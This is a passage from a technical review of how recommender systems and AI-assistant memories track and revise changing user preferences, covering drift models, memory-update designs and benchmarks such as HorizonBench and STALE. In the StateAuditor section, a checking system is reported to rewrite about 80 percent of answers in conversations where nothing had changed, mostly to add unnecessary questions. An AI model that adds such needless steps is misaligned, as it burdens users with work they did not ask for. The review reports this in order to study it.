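where y is 1 for a detailed choice and 0 for a short one. Suppose p is 80 percent and the user picks the short answer. If P′ is 0.2, because she has made many recent choices, p falls only to 77 percent. If a long silence has raised P′ to 2, it falls to 54 percent. The system then treats the two answers as almost equally good, which is a reasonable response to one contrary choice after a long absence.

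Tracking uncertainty may add little when results arrive often. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) compares Glicko with the older Elo system, which stores only a rating for each player, and reports qualitatively similar results in almost all its experiments.

These methods also respond slowly to sudden changes. In the Kalman filter, the gain depends on the timing of the readings but not on their values, so the filter's estimated uncertainty is the same after ten large prediction errors in a row as after ten accurate predictions. If the preference in the rating example jumped, about a fifth of the error would remain after ten daily ratings. Glickman (2001), in *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances*, attributes the problem to the fixed drift variance and lets the variance change over time.

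The random-step model also can't predict which way a preference will change. *Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences* (2015) criticizes an early recommender that used the Kalman filter for this limitation. A more general filter multiplies the old preferences by a matrix before each reading, so it could predict, for example, that a parent's interest in baby clothes will give way to an interest in toys.

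### Preferences that follow the calendar

If a user wants short answers on workdays and long ones at weekends, a Kalman filter will spend part of every Monday and Saturday catching up. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *HyperBandit*, avoid this by making the user model depend on the time of the week. They divide each day into five sessions, such as morning and noon, which gives 35 periods a week. The expected reward for recommending item a to user u in period p is

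reward = c_a · Θ_p · c_u

where c_a and c_u are lists of 25 numbers that describe the item and the user, and the matrix Θ_p describes how users' features relate to their preferences in that period. A hypernetwork, which is a neural network that produces the parameters of another model, generates Θ_p from the period. The system then picks an item with an upper-confidence-bound rule. On a Monday morning it uses what it learned on earlier Monday mornings, so it doesn't have to detect a change or relearn anything.

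The researchers tested the method on video recommendations from the app Kwai and on ten months of check-ins at places in New York and Tokyo from the service Foursquare. At each step the system chose among 25 categories of video or place. The table gives the total reward as a multiple of what random choices earned:

| Algorithm | Kwai | New York | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperBandit, full matrix | 3.2 | 8.3 | 14.5 |
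| LinUCB, assumes no change | 2.6 | 4.9 | 10.2 |
| dLinUCB, detects changes | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.4 |

Wu and colleagues' dLinUCB did worse than the algorithm that ignores change. Shen and colleagues attribute this to dLinUCB discarding what it has learned, which is a mistake when the old preference will soon return.

The Kwai result provides little evidence about how much people's habits repeat from week to week, because the researchers created ten weeks of data by sampling repeatedly from a single week. The Foursquare data are real, but a check-in at the office on a Monday morning reflects where someone has to be more than where she likes to be. Training the hypernetwork also mattered more in New York than in Tokyo. When the researchers left it at its random starting values, the score fell from 8.3 to 5.6 in New York but only from 14.5 to 13.3 in Tokyo. Most of the lead over LinUCB in Tokyo therefore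 didn't require learning how preferences vary over the week.

All users share the same 35 matrices, so HyperBandit learns a weekly rhythm for people with similar features rather than for each individual. A nurse on night shifts may get recommendations timed for office workers. A weekly rhythm also isn't useful everywhere, as Koren tried adding periodic effects to his model of film ratings and found none that predicted much.

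### Learning drift from the order of events

A sequence recommender takes a person's past items in order and learns to predict the next one, without a formula for drift. SASRec (Wang-Cheng Kang and Julian McAuley, 2018) does this with self-attention, the mechanism behind today's language models. It turns each past item into a list of numbers, weights the items by their relevance to the prediction, and combines them into one representation of the user. The candidate that best matches this representation gets the highest score. Because the model is trained on many people's histories, it can learn that an interest in prams usually passes within a year or two, while an interest in running shoes persists.

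SASRec uses the order of the items but not their dates, so a gap of a day looks the same as a gap of a year. TiSASRec, from 2020, adds the time intervals between items. Neither model separates a change in preference from an ordinary sequence of purchases. Someone who buys a camera and then a memory card hasn't changed her taste, but both models learn that pattern the same way they would learn a real change.

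In *MEMOIR*, Bae (2026) tries to model how a person's preferences change. The system divides the person's purchases and reviews into calendar months, describes each month in words, and uses a small language model to turn each description into an embedding. The difference between the last two embeddings gives the direction of change, and a second network predicts the next month's embedding. The user model combines a recency-weighted average of the monthly embeddings with the direction of change and the predicted embedding. Two people who now buy the same sportswear therefore get different user models if one has just started exercising. Training also rewards changes that continue in the same direction, which Bae acknowledges suits seasonal tastes poorly.

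Bae tested MEMOIR on Amazon reviews of electronics and clothing by 99,355 users. The main measure, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the item the user chose next is nearer the top of a list of ten. MEMOIR scored 0.0643, 18 percent more than SASRec's 0.0543 but practically the same as UniSRec's 0.0641. UniSRec is a 2022 model that represents items by their text and does nothing special to handle drift. It placed the right item in the top ten more often than MEMOIR did, in 11.8 percent of cases compared with 10.8 percent.

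Modeling drift doesn't seem to explain MEMOIR's lead over SASRec. Removing the monthly windows lowered the score by only 1.6 percent, and removing the part of the training on the direction of change made almost no difference. Bae also divided users by how much they drifted. MEMOIR beat SASRec by about 5 percent among those who drifted most and by 49 percent among those who drifted least, the opposite of what one would expect if the gain came from modeling drift.

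Bae's measure of drift may be part of the problem. The drift score averages three quantities: how much the mix of product categories differs from one month to the next, how much the user's average rating varies, and what share of items are new to the user. The first averages 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Bae takes as a sign that preferences change constantly. But a shopper who bought one item a month, chosen at random from five categories, would average 0.8 without any change in taste. New items are also weak evidence of changing taste, since few people buy the same headphones twice.

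### Updating a large model for the users who changed

In a recommender built on a large language model, all users share the same weights, and retraining them whenever new data arrive is expensive. Training only on the new data is cheap, but it can make recommendations worse for people who haven't used the service recently. Continual adapters for assistants face a similar problem of forgetting. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient LLM-based Evolutional Recommendation with Locate-Forget-Update Paradigm*, present EvoRec, which limits the damage in three steps:

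1. **Locate.** Run each active user's history through the model with and without the new items, and find the layer whose internal activity differs most. Select the 30 percent of layers that come up most often.
2. **Forget.** Use SASRec to score how well each old item fits the user's current interests, and drop the items that fit worst.
3. **Update.** Train small added sets of weights in the selected layers only, with a penalty for changing the predictions for inactive users.

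The researchers tested this on Amazon purchases of beauty products and toys. The model had to pick the item the user chose next from a list of 30. With TALLRec, one of four language-model recommenders in the study, the results on toys were:

| Update method | Correct for recently active users | Correct for all users | Update time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 32.1% | none |
| Retraining on all data | 36.7% | 32.9% | 132 minutes |
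| Training on new data only | 33.4% | 30.6% | 6.4 minutes |
| EvoRec | 38.7% | 33.6% | 7.9 minutes |

EvoRec's lead over full retraining among the roughly 600 recently active users amounts to only about 12 people, but it also led with the other three recommenders and on beauty products. Choosing the right layers to update mattered more than forgetting old items. Accuracy for active users fell to 34.5 percent when the researchers updated randomly chosen layers, and to 37.2 percent when they kept all the old items. Dropping the two worst-fitting items from each history gave the best results, but dropping four was worse than dropping none. This fits Koren's finding that old data still contain useful information.

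In EvoRec, Liu and colleagues treat everyone who buys something after a cutoff date as having changed preferences, and everyone else as stable, without measuring drift. This misclassifies a customer who reorders her usual shampoo as changed, and it misses one who stopped buying because she lost interest in the shop's products.

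## Revising what an assistant remembers about a user

A recommender has to infer from clicks and purchases that a user's tastes have changed, but people sometimes tell an assistant what they want. The assistant can use these statements in later conversations through written notes, a search of individual past messages, or an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights trained for one user.

### From a remark to a new note

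Suppose the assistant has noted that our user "prefers detailed answers". While asking about an invoice, she adds, "Keep it short from now on, I read these on my phone."

*Pulse* (2026) describes a memory system in which a language model first extracts a claim from the user's message, such as "prefers short answers". The system stores each claim with the words that support it and the time from which it applies. A preference the user describes as lasting can go into the system's notes about them, while a temporary choice, such as a short answer for one presentation, stays attached to its task. The system saves new claims only when the conversation ends.

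The assistant then searches for notes that might conflict with the claim, usually by similarity of meaning, and finds "prefers detailed answers". Next it must decide what to do with the claim and the note. *Does Memory Need Graphs?* (2026) lists the common operations as add, update, delete and no operation.

Designers disagree about when to update an entry and when to delete it. *Memory-R2* (2026) instructs the language model to delete an entry only when a new fact explicitly contradicts it, and never just because the entry is old. An update must also keep everything that is still true, so a note about a trip to Paris and Rome shouldn't be rewritten as a trip to Paris. *AMA* (2026) updates the conflicting entry by default, and deletes it only if the user asks the assistant to forget something or if the entry has passed a fixed age limit. Under either set of rules, the notes would no longer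 show that our user ever preferred detail.

*MEMOIR: A Training-Free Memory Lifecycle for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which shares only its short name with Bae's recommender, makes deletion harder. It prompts the language model to look for any reading in which the old entry is still true alongside the new one. Here, she may want short answers on her phone and detailed ones at her desk, so the model would probably keep both notes. This protects a preference that may still hold in some situations, but it leaves the assistant with two notes that call for different answers.

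Finally, the assistant has to find the new note when it applies. If she asks next week how to renew her passport, a search for notes about passports won't return one about the length of answers. Preferences that apply to every question therefore belong in a short profile included in every prompt.

### Keeping the old preference

*MoM* (2026) compares three ways of handling a changed fact. Applied to our user, they work as follows:

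| Design | What the memory holds after the update | Can it say what she preferred before? | Can it undo a mistaken update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | "Prefers short answers" | No | No |
| Dated entries | Both preferences, each with the period in which it applied | Yes | No |
| Current view with sources (MoM) | The current preference, plus the old one with a record of where it came from and what replaced it | Yes | Yes |

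If the assistant mistakes a passing state for a lasting change, being able to undo the update means it doesn't have to relearn the old preference. Keeping the old value also helps it interpret remarks such as "go back to how you used to do it". MoM can also leave a conflict unresolved. If two messages name different meeting rooms and nothing indicates which is right, it keeps both until a later message does.

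Other memories may depend on the one that changed. *PACMI* (2026) records these links and gives each memory one of four states: active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. If a hotel sells out, the note that it had rooms becomes superseded, and a conclusion based on that note needs verification. Similarly, if the assistant had concluded from our user's taste for detail that her weekly summary should be two pages long, it should check before sending another that long.

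Keeping old entries without marking them as superseded can severely harm an assistant's performance. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) removed the marking from its own system, which then had to choose between old and current values each time it answered a question. The system became less accurate and made up more answers. *TEPA* (2026) ran a test in which recent feedback contradicted an old profile. After a full reversal of preferences, a memory that only added entries succeeded 13.8 percent of the time, compared with 83.7 percent for an assistant with no memory.

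Letting newer entries override older ones helped, but over the whole test it still did worse than using no memory. The full TEPA system checks new preferences before adopting them and deactivates the old ones they replace. It succeeded 91 percent of the time, a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of using no memory. The test gives an advantage to systems without memory, since the current session already supplies the new preference, but the results do show that a badly maintained memory can be worse than none.

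### Storing the change itself

Even when two notes are dated, the language model still has to work out how they are related. *TRANSMEM* (2026) therefore stores the change as a separate record, with the old preference, the new one, the type of change, the reason for it and the date it took effect. For our user, the record would show that she switched from preferring detailed answers to preferring short ones because she now reads on her phone.

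To find such changes, the system first compares each message with summaries of existing topics. A message that matches none of them starts a new topic. Otherwise, the system calculates the share of things named in the message that are already linked to the closest topic. It treats the message as a continuation of that topic if the share is high and as a candidate for a change if it is low. Once enough candidates accumulate, a language model compares them with older facts and records the changes it finds. Waiting for several candidates reduces false alarms from a single ambiguous message but delays the response to a clear one.

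The rule can miss plain reversals. If the notes about a user mention sushi and the user writes "I've gone off sushi", everything named in the message is already linked to the topic, so the system treats the message as a continuation. It still stores the statement as an ordinary fact, but doesn't check whether the preference has changed.

The system retrieves the facts most similar to a question, then follows links from them to records of change. It accepts a record only if it is relevant enough to the question and to the records already accepted, so the system can follow a long series of changes without collecting unrelated ones. This helps when a question doesn't mention the event that changed the answer.

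The main test was PersonaMem, a set of multiple-choice questions about users whose preferences change over many conversations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two sizes of language model and two lengths of history, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

| Model and history | All questions: TransMem | All questions: best other memory system | Latest preference: TransMem | Latest preference: best other memory system |
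|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, 32,000 tokens | 56.8 | 53.1 | 58.8 | 70.6 |
| 27 billion weights, 32,000 tokens | 69.3 | 64.4 | 82.4 | 70.6 |
| 8 billion weights, 128,000 tokens | 48.0 | 46.3 | 56.8 | 56.6 |
| 27 billion weights, 128,000 tokens | 64.7 | 61.6 | 69.2 | 70.5 |

TransMem had the best overall score each time. Its clearest advantage, about five points with either model on the longer histories, was on questions that apply a preference to a new situation. It showed no clear advantage in identifying what the user wants now. On the 689 questions about the latest preference in the longer histories, TransMem with the smaller model answered one more correctly than a plain search of past messages, and with the larger model it answered nine fewer than Zep, a memory system with dated entries. The shorter histories had only 17 such questions, too few to support a conclusion.

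The records seem to help, since TransMem scored lowest in all four settings without them. When TransMem retrieved the records by similarity to the question instead of following links, the smaller model's score fell from 56.8 to 54.3 percent on the shorter histories and from 48.0 to 46.9 percent on the longer ones.

### Scoring past turns by how much they help

An assistant that searches old conversations has no note to revise. It has to retrieve the turn with the new preference and ignore the turn with the old one, although both are about the same subject. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences*, propose ranking turns by how much they help the language model reach the right answer. For a question q, a correct answer a and a past turn c, the score is

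score(c) = log P(a | q, c) − log P(a | q)

This is the logarithm of a Bayes factor, the ratio by which a piece of evidence changes a probability. Suppose our user asks how overdraft fees work, and the correct answer is short. Without any history, the model gives that answer a probability of 30 percent. Her message "keep it short from now on" raises it to 60 percent, for a score of 0.69. An old chat about bank charges leaves it at 30 percent and scores zero, even though its topic is closer to the question. An old request for every detail might lower it to 15 percent, for a score of −0.69.

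The assistant can't calculate this score in use, because it doesn't know the correct answer. Qin and colleagues replace it with log P(q | c) − log P(q), which measures how much a turn helps predict the question. They offer a proof that the two scores rank turns in the same order if each turn determines the answer without help from the question and all turns support the answer about equally. But under those conditions the original score is the same for every turn, so there is no order to preserve. The second condition also fails when a preference has changed, because the old and new preferences support different answers.

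The substitute score therefore only narrows the history to 10 or 20 turns. A language model trained on the original score then decides whether to use memory at all and selects up to five turns, which it sees in chronological order. The same model also learned to answer the questions.

Across four benchmarks, the system averaged 84.9 percent, compared with 65.6 percent for the best existing memory system. Most of this lead came from training. An untrained model given the turns with the best original scores, a selection that requires knowing the correct answers, averaged only 66.1 percent. Qin and colleagues warn against attributing the whole lead to better retrieval.

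To isolate the effect of the Bayes factor, the researchers trained another version on ordinary similarity scores. Both versions scored 75.7 percent on PersonaMem, the benchmark with changing user profiles. That part of the test had only 74 questions about three simulated people, and the researchers had dropped questions for which they found no useful evidence in the history. On a benchmark of implicit preferences, the Bayes factor raised accuracy from 68.6 to 77.3 percent. It may be good for finding indirect evidence of what someone likes, but these results don't suggest that it helps distinguish old preferences from new ones.

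### Retraining a user's adapter

An adapter can learn habits that are hard to put into a note, such as how a person writes. Revising it means more training, which can damage what it learned before. In *SPRInG*, Kim and Kim (2026) try to limit this by training only on the interactions that seem to show a change. They score each one by

score = log P_base − log P_adapter + α · log P_base

where P_base and P_adapter are the probabilities that the language model gives to the user's text without and with her current adapter, and α is 1. The first two terms are large when the adapter makes the text less likely, as an adapter trained on detailed answers would do with a short one. The last term lowers the score of text that the original model finds improbable, since it may be garbled.

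In each period, the system trains the adapter on the 30 percent of interactions with the highest scores. It keeps up to 50 interactions that the updated adapter still predicts badly, and searches them when writing something new. If it finds relevant ones, it averages the next-word probabilities it gets with and without them.

Kim and Kim tested this on the dated writing of 100 researchers and 100 Amazon reviewers. The measure, ROUGE-1, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the generated text shares more words with what the person actually wrote. These are the results for the adapter alone:

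| Interactions used for training | Research abstracts | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| Random 30% | 0.312 | 0.312 |
| Highest-scoring 30% | 0.324 | 0.313 |
| Lowest-scoring 30% | 0.284 | 0.309 |

The score helped with abstracts, but for reviews it was almost no better than picking interactions at random. Reviews probably reflect personal taste more, while a researcher's abstracts change whenever she starts a new project. Searching the stored examples raised the full system to 0.350 for abstracts and 0.326 for reviews, higher than every other method in the study.

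The score measures how unfamiliar an interaction is to the adapter, not whether the change will last. A week of short answers before a deadline would score just as high as the start of a lasting preference. The system also trains on 30 percent of the interactions in every period, even if nothing has changed. Kim and Kim acknowledge that passing noise and abrupt changes of topic can produce "false drift".

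### Weights that fade

Continual learning, the usual approach to updating a model over time, is designed to prevent forgetting. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, argue that this is the wrong goal for facts about a user. It may be useful to remember for years that someone works as a teacher, but not what she had for breakfast. In their tests, the best continual learning method recalled 82 percent of the facts that were still valid but never detected that a fact had expired.

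The system divides part of an adapter into 32 columns of weights and stores each fact in two of them. Each column decays at its own rate. For each new fact, a small network called a controller sets whether to store it, how many training steps to use and how fast its columns decay. A second adapter, trained in advance, outputs "Unknown" when a fact has decayed too far.

The researchers tested the system on 15 simulated users whose lives spanned several years. Averaged over five kinds of facts, it was correct 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a retrieval system with a language model of the same size. The two were almost equal on facts whose value changes, such as the user's current project, at 56 and 55 percent. The new system's largest gain was on recurring routines, where it scored 76 percent and retrieval scored 42 percent.

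It got only 40 percent of stable facts right. When a new fact uses a column that already holds an older one, the new fact's decay rate replaces the old one's. If a peanut allergy shared a column with yesterday's lunch, the part of the allergy's record in that column would start fading as fast as the lunch. Reserving separate columns for lasting facts largely solved this, but doubled the adapter's size from 11 to 22 megabytes per user.

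When the researchers gave the retrieval system the true lifespan of each fact, its score rose to 64 percent with the small language model and 82 percent with a much larger one. The larger model scored 53 percent when it had to work out which facts were still valid. Most of its errors therefore came from not knowing how long a fact would last, a problem that storing facts in weights does not remove.

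### ChatGPT's background rewriting

ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, saved notes during conversations, mostly when users asked it to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of its current system, acknowledges that these notes often became outdated. The new system works in the background, using many past conversations to rewrite what ChatGPT remembers. After a trip, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", so that ChatGPT stops suggesting restaurants there. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile under headings such as work and travel.

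OpenAI tested the system on questions whose correct answer depends on how much time has passed. The success rate rose from 52.2 percent for the 2025 version to 75.1 percent, according to The Decoder and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. On a separate test of how well the system follows users' preferences, the rate rose from 55.3 to 71.3 percent.

Neither figure measures how well ChatGPT notices a change of taste. ChatGPT can revise a note about a trip once the trip's end date passes, without any new evidence about the user, but a preference for detailed answers has no end date. In OpenAI's example for the preference test, a vegetarian asks for meal ideas, so ChatGPT has to apply a preference that hasn't changed.

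Users can correct the profile, but they can't see everything behind it. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete its source. To remove a saved memory completely, users must delete the memory, the chat it came from, and any other copies. Because the system draws on old chats, an outdated preference that remains in them could plausibly return to the profile.

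### Which instruction takes precedence

Alibaba's voice assistant has explicit rules for such cases. Deng, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report*:

- What the user asks for now takes precedence over any stored preference.
- A preference the user stated takes precedence over one the system inferred.
- The system adds an inferred preference only if evidence from several sessions supports it.
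- A delayed background update can't overwrite a newer correction.
- The system can't automatically add a preference again once the user has rejected it.

If our user asks for one short answer, the assistant gives her one and keeps the note about detail. If she later deletes a note that she prefers short answers, the system won't infer that preference again from her old chats. These rules seem sensible but are untested. The report's experiments measure how well and how fast the assistant completes tasks in a car, not how well it remembers people.

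The rule that favors stated preferences over inferred ones can also preserve outdated preferences. Suppose a user said a year ago that she wanted detailed answers, but has picked the shorter answer in every session since the spring without saying that her preference changed. The system may correctly infer that she now prefers short answers, but her old statement still takes precedence. She would have to ask for a short answer each time, or realize that the assistant is still following her old statement and correct it.

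## Why language models keep using outdated preferences

An assistant can act on an outdated preference for two reasons. In a retrieval failure, the search misses the evidence of the change, so the language model never receives it. In an update failure, the model has the evidence but still answers according to the old preference. Better search can fix retrieval failures but not update failures.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures retrieval failure on real facts that change, such as which team an athlete plays for. The memory held every version of each fact. For questions about the current version, a search by similarity of meaning ranked an outdated one first 53 percent of the time, because old and current versions both name the athlete and match the question about equally well. Sorting the top two results by date cut this to 5 percent, but the outdated version usually stayed among the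 results, where it could still mislead the model. Murshed also compared two systems that returned the same statement first for every question, only one of which kept the old versions. When the statements showed no dates, the old versions lowered accuracy by 29.5 points for one language model and 65.6 for another.

In these cases someone had at least written the new fact down. A user whose preference changes may never say so.

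### The HorizonBench test

HorizonBench tests whether models can work out a change in a user's preferences. For each change, a language model invents a life event for a simulated user and new values for two to five related preferences. It then writes a short conversation in which the user mentions the event but not the new preferences. Later conversations don't always express them. Six months of conversation come to about 4,300 turns, or 163,000 tokens.

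One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup in September, she tells the assistant that stories and imagery help her. Several events follow, including a fire at the restaurant and a national heritage award, and by the end of November she prefers step-by-step plans. In December, nervous about a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost. The model must choose among a story, a three-step plan, a series of questions, some quick tips and open-ended empathy. All five replies suit the moment, but the story fits her old preference and only the plan fits her current one.

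The benchmark has 4,245 such questions about 360 simulated users, and 59 percent of the questions involve a preference that has changed. Li and colleagues gave 25 models the full histories. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 52.8 percent correct, and ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from random guessing. Average accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. When models got a changed preference wrong, they chose the old value 29.2 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options.

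### How scores can fall below chance

The low scores come partly from how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They gave 45,006 candidate questions to five models without the full history and kept only those that all five got wrong. This removed questions whose correct answer a model could recognize without knowing the user.

If the five models had guessed independently at random, about 33 percent of the questions would have remained (0.8 to the fifth power). Only 9.4 percent did, so the correct reply must often have looked like the best one anyway. In most of the remaining questions, another reply looks better, so a model that can't work out the user's preference and picks the most appealing reply instead will do worse than random guessing.

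The 52.8 percent comes from deliberately hard questions, so it is not an estimate of how often an assistant gets its users' preferences right. With a looser filter, which kept questions that at least three of the five models got wrong, average accuracy rose by about 12 points and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7 percent.

### How much of the difficulty comes from change

Models also gave wrong answers to 72 percent of the questions about unchanged preferences, so the 2.7-point gap is small by comparison. Most of the benchmark's difficulty is in finding and applying any preference, changed or not.

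How often models choose the old value when they make an error depends heavily on which language model wrote the question. They chose it in 38.2 percent of their errors on questions written by OpenAI's o3, but in only 25.7 percent on those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6 percent on those by Gemini 3 Flash. Claude and Gemini wrote 77 percent of the questions, and the rates on their questions are about what evenly spread errors would produce. The gap in accuracy is more consistent, at 2.5 to 2.9 points for all three question writers, so it is better evidence that change itself causes errors.

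The gap grew from 2.9 to 5.7 points in a version with shorter histories, where each question came no more than two weeks after the user had last expressed the preference. Accuracy on unchanged preferences rose slightly, from 28.9 to 31.4 percent. These results are consistent with a shorter history making a preference easier to find without making a change easier to recognize, although only 233 questions in this version involved a change.

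### Giving models only the relevant conversations

Finding the evidence does not seem to be the main obstacle, since searching for it did not help. When Li and colleagues replaced the full history with ten turns, selected by keywords, similarity of meaning or recency, accuracy on changed preferences fell for all five models in the test. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 52.1 percent to between 40 and 43 percent, depending on the method.

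A search based on a request for confidence before a debate is unlikely to find a conversation about a restaurant fire, because the two have little in common. The keyword search found the conversation about the event for 18.5 percent of questions, compared with the 22.1 percent expected from selecting turns at random.

This can't be the whole explanation, because in about two thirds of the histories the user expressed the new preference more often than the old one. Models weren't reliably more accurate in those cases. On o3's questions, they were right 20.8 percent of the time when the new preference came up more often, and 34.4 percent when the old one did.

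A more direct test used 200 questions about changed preferences and two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Li and colleagues kept only the conversations that expressed the old preference, mentioned the event or expressed the new preference. They then added one sentence in which the user says that her preference has changed and names the new one:

| What the model received | Typical length in tokens | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
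|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 117,000 | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 5,300 | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and the added sentence | 5,300 | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Neither model did better with the shorter input, so the length of the history was not the problem. The added sentence raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, which suggests that they had often failed to infer the change from the evidence in the input.

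The evidence that stating the change helps is stronger for GPT-6 Astra than for Gemini 4 Argon. When Li and colleagues added a sentence about clearing out an email inbox instead of a statement of the change, GPT-6 Astra's score hardly moved, but Gemini 4 Argon's rose by 4.6 points, nearly half its gain from the statement on the same questions. That rise may be due to chance, but it leaves uncertain how much the statement itself helped Gemini 4 Argon.

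Even after the user had stated the new preference, GPT-6 Astra got 51 percent of the questions wrong and chose the old value in about a quarter of its answers. It had little trouble understanding the options. When shown one reply at a time, both models correctly named the preference that reply expressed about 82 percent of the time. So models fail both to infer changes and to apply changes the user has stated.

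Taking notes didn't help either. Both models read the relevant conversations, took notes under instructions to record any changed preference, and answered from the notes. Their scores fell to 21.5 and 42.0 percent.

### Does the new preference follow from the event?

A critic could say that it is reasonable for the models not to update a preference right away. Someone whose restaurant burns down might want stories more than ever, and the "correct" answer is only a language model's prediction of what she would want.

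Li and colleagues tested this objection with 60 questions. Three annotators saw the old preference and what the user had said about the event, then chose which of the five values described her afterwards. The majority picked the designated value on 86.7 percent of the questions. With so few questions, the true figure could be from about 76 to 93 percent, but it is far above what the models achieved. On the 42 questions where all three annotators picked the designated value, the original 25 models averaged only 29.9 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3 percent and Gemini 4 Argon 76.2 percent. Ambiguous questions therefore explain few of the errors.

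But the annotators had an easier task, because they saw the relevant event next to the old preference and had to say what the user was like "after the event", which hints that something had changed. Their answers show which new preference fits the event best, but not whether the event would change the preference at all. In the simulation, only 15 percent of life events change any preferences, close to the rate in the survey of real people. An assistant that kept an old preference after a typical life event would usually be right. Changes are far more common in the benchmark, so assistants lose points for caution that may be sensible with real users.

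### Knowing that something changed and acting on it

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) separates recognizing a change from acting on it. Its benchmark has 400 scenarios, mostly about users' circumstances and habits, in which a later remark makes an earlier statement untrue without explicitly contradicting it. In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for an apartment in Portland. In the other half, the model has to connect two different things, as when a user who cycles to work mentions breaking a leg.

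Each scenario comes with three questions. The table shows how often Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the study, answered them correctly:

| What the question does | Example | Both remarks on the same thing | Connected things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old statement still holds | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old statement for granted | Plan the upkeep of the bike the user rides every day | 30% | 14% |
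| Depends on the change without mentioning it | Suggest a commute for this week | 71% | 55% |

The model scored 55.2 percent overall. It usually recognized a change when asked about it directly, but rarely challenged questions worded as if nothing had changed. This is a serious weakness in an assistant because people's requests contain many assumptions.

Memory systems had the same problem. For questions that assumed the old statement was still true, the strongest existing system, LightMem, retrieved the new evidence 77.5 percent of the time, but it still failed on 99 percent of the questions where it had retrieved that evidence. The problem began when LightMem stored the new remark. Its search found the matching old entry in 60.5 percent of cases, but it judged that only 3.3 percent of those entries needed an update. LightMem ran on GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, so a newer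 model might judge better.

Chao and colleagues also measured attention inside two Qwen models. The models seemed to draw on both the old and new remarks when they reached the question, with little sign that they had connected the two earlier. Correct answers tended to come with relatively more attention to the new remark. This is only a correlation, but it fits the pattern in the table. If a model weighs old and new evidence only when it processes the question, a question that repeats the old assumption can make it favor the old evidence.

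### Two remedies

Chao and colleagues' own system, CUPMem, settles conflicts when new information arrives. It sorts memories into a fixed set of topics, such as health and daily routine. When the user reports a change, it searches the topics that the change could affect. For example, if the user reports a broken leg, it finds the note about cycling. A language model then decides whether to keep each old memory, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current state as unknown. Stale memories remain as history, but the assistant can't base an answer on them.

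With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. On questions that assumed the old statement was still true, the score rose from zero to 78 percent for one type of scenario and 75 percent for the other. But it reached only 32 and 43 percent on questions that depended on the change without mentioning it, so a correct memory doesn't ensure that a model will use it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored much higher on those questions with no memory system.

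CUPMem also uses many tokens. When *TRACE* (2026) reran it with a Qwen model on small groups of scenarios with connected changes, CUPMem scored between 70 and 90 percent but used about 2 million tokens per group, or roughly 100,000 per scenario.

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, correct the answer instead of the memory. They note that an answer can depend on an outdated belief without stating it. For example, a list of weekend ideas may make sense only in Seattle without mentioning where the user lives. GPT-5.5 checked draft answers by extracting their assumptions. It found the outdated assumption in at least 88 percent of cases when the question had raised it, but in only 38 percent when the request was open-ended.

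The StateAuditor system works in the opposite direction. It lists what has changed about the user, checks whether the draft fits each current value, and rewrites the draft if it doesn't. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, this raised the score on STALE from 39.5 to 73.6 percent. The full system also rewrote about 80 percent of answers in test conversations where nothing had changed, mostly to add an unnecessary question. A version that only made repairs rewrote 3 percent of those answers and scored 72.3 percent on STALE.

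Sun and He also tested a model on 120 HorizonBench questions, giving it a memory that stated the old and new value for every change. Its drafts expressed the current preference 30.8 percent of the time and the old one 29 percent. StateAuditor raised the first figure to 45.8 percent and lowered the second to 20 percent. The model wrote free answers instead of choosing from five options, so these scores aren't comparable with those of Li and colleagues. But because the memory already stated each change, a failure to infer the changes can't explain the errors in the drafts.

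### Repeated changes over weeks and months

HorizonBench and STALE mostly ask about one change at a time. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, present Memora, which simulates up to three months of frequent updates and deletions. Its score counts outdated information in an answer separately from missing information:

score = max(0, p − λ·(1 − f))

Here p is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, f is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the share of the question's criteria that concern outdated facts. An answer that includes all three required facts and the one outdated fact scores 0.75, whereas an ordinary recall test would give it full marks.

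Six memory systems lost an average of 18.2 points out of a possible 300 for outdated facts over a week, and 29.5 over three months. The kind of failure depended on the task. Of 25 faulty recommendations the researchers examined, 16 relied on outdated memories, as when an agent suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved on to contemporary fiction. In factual recall tasks, 18 of 25 errors came from incomplete retrieval.

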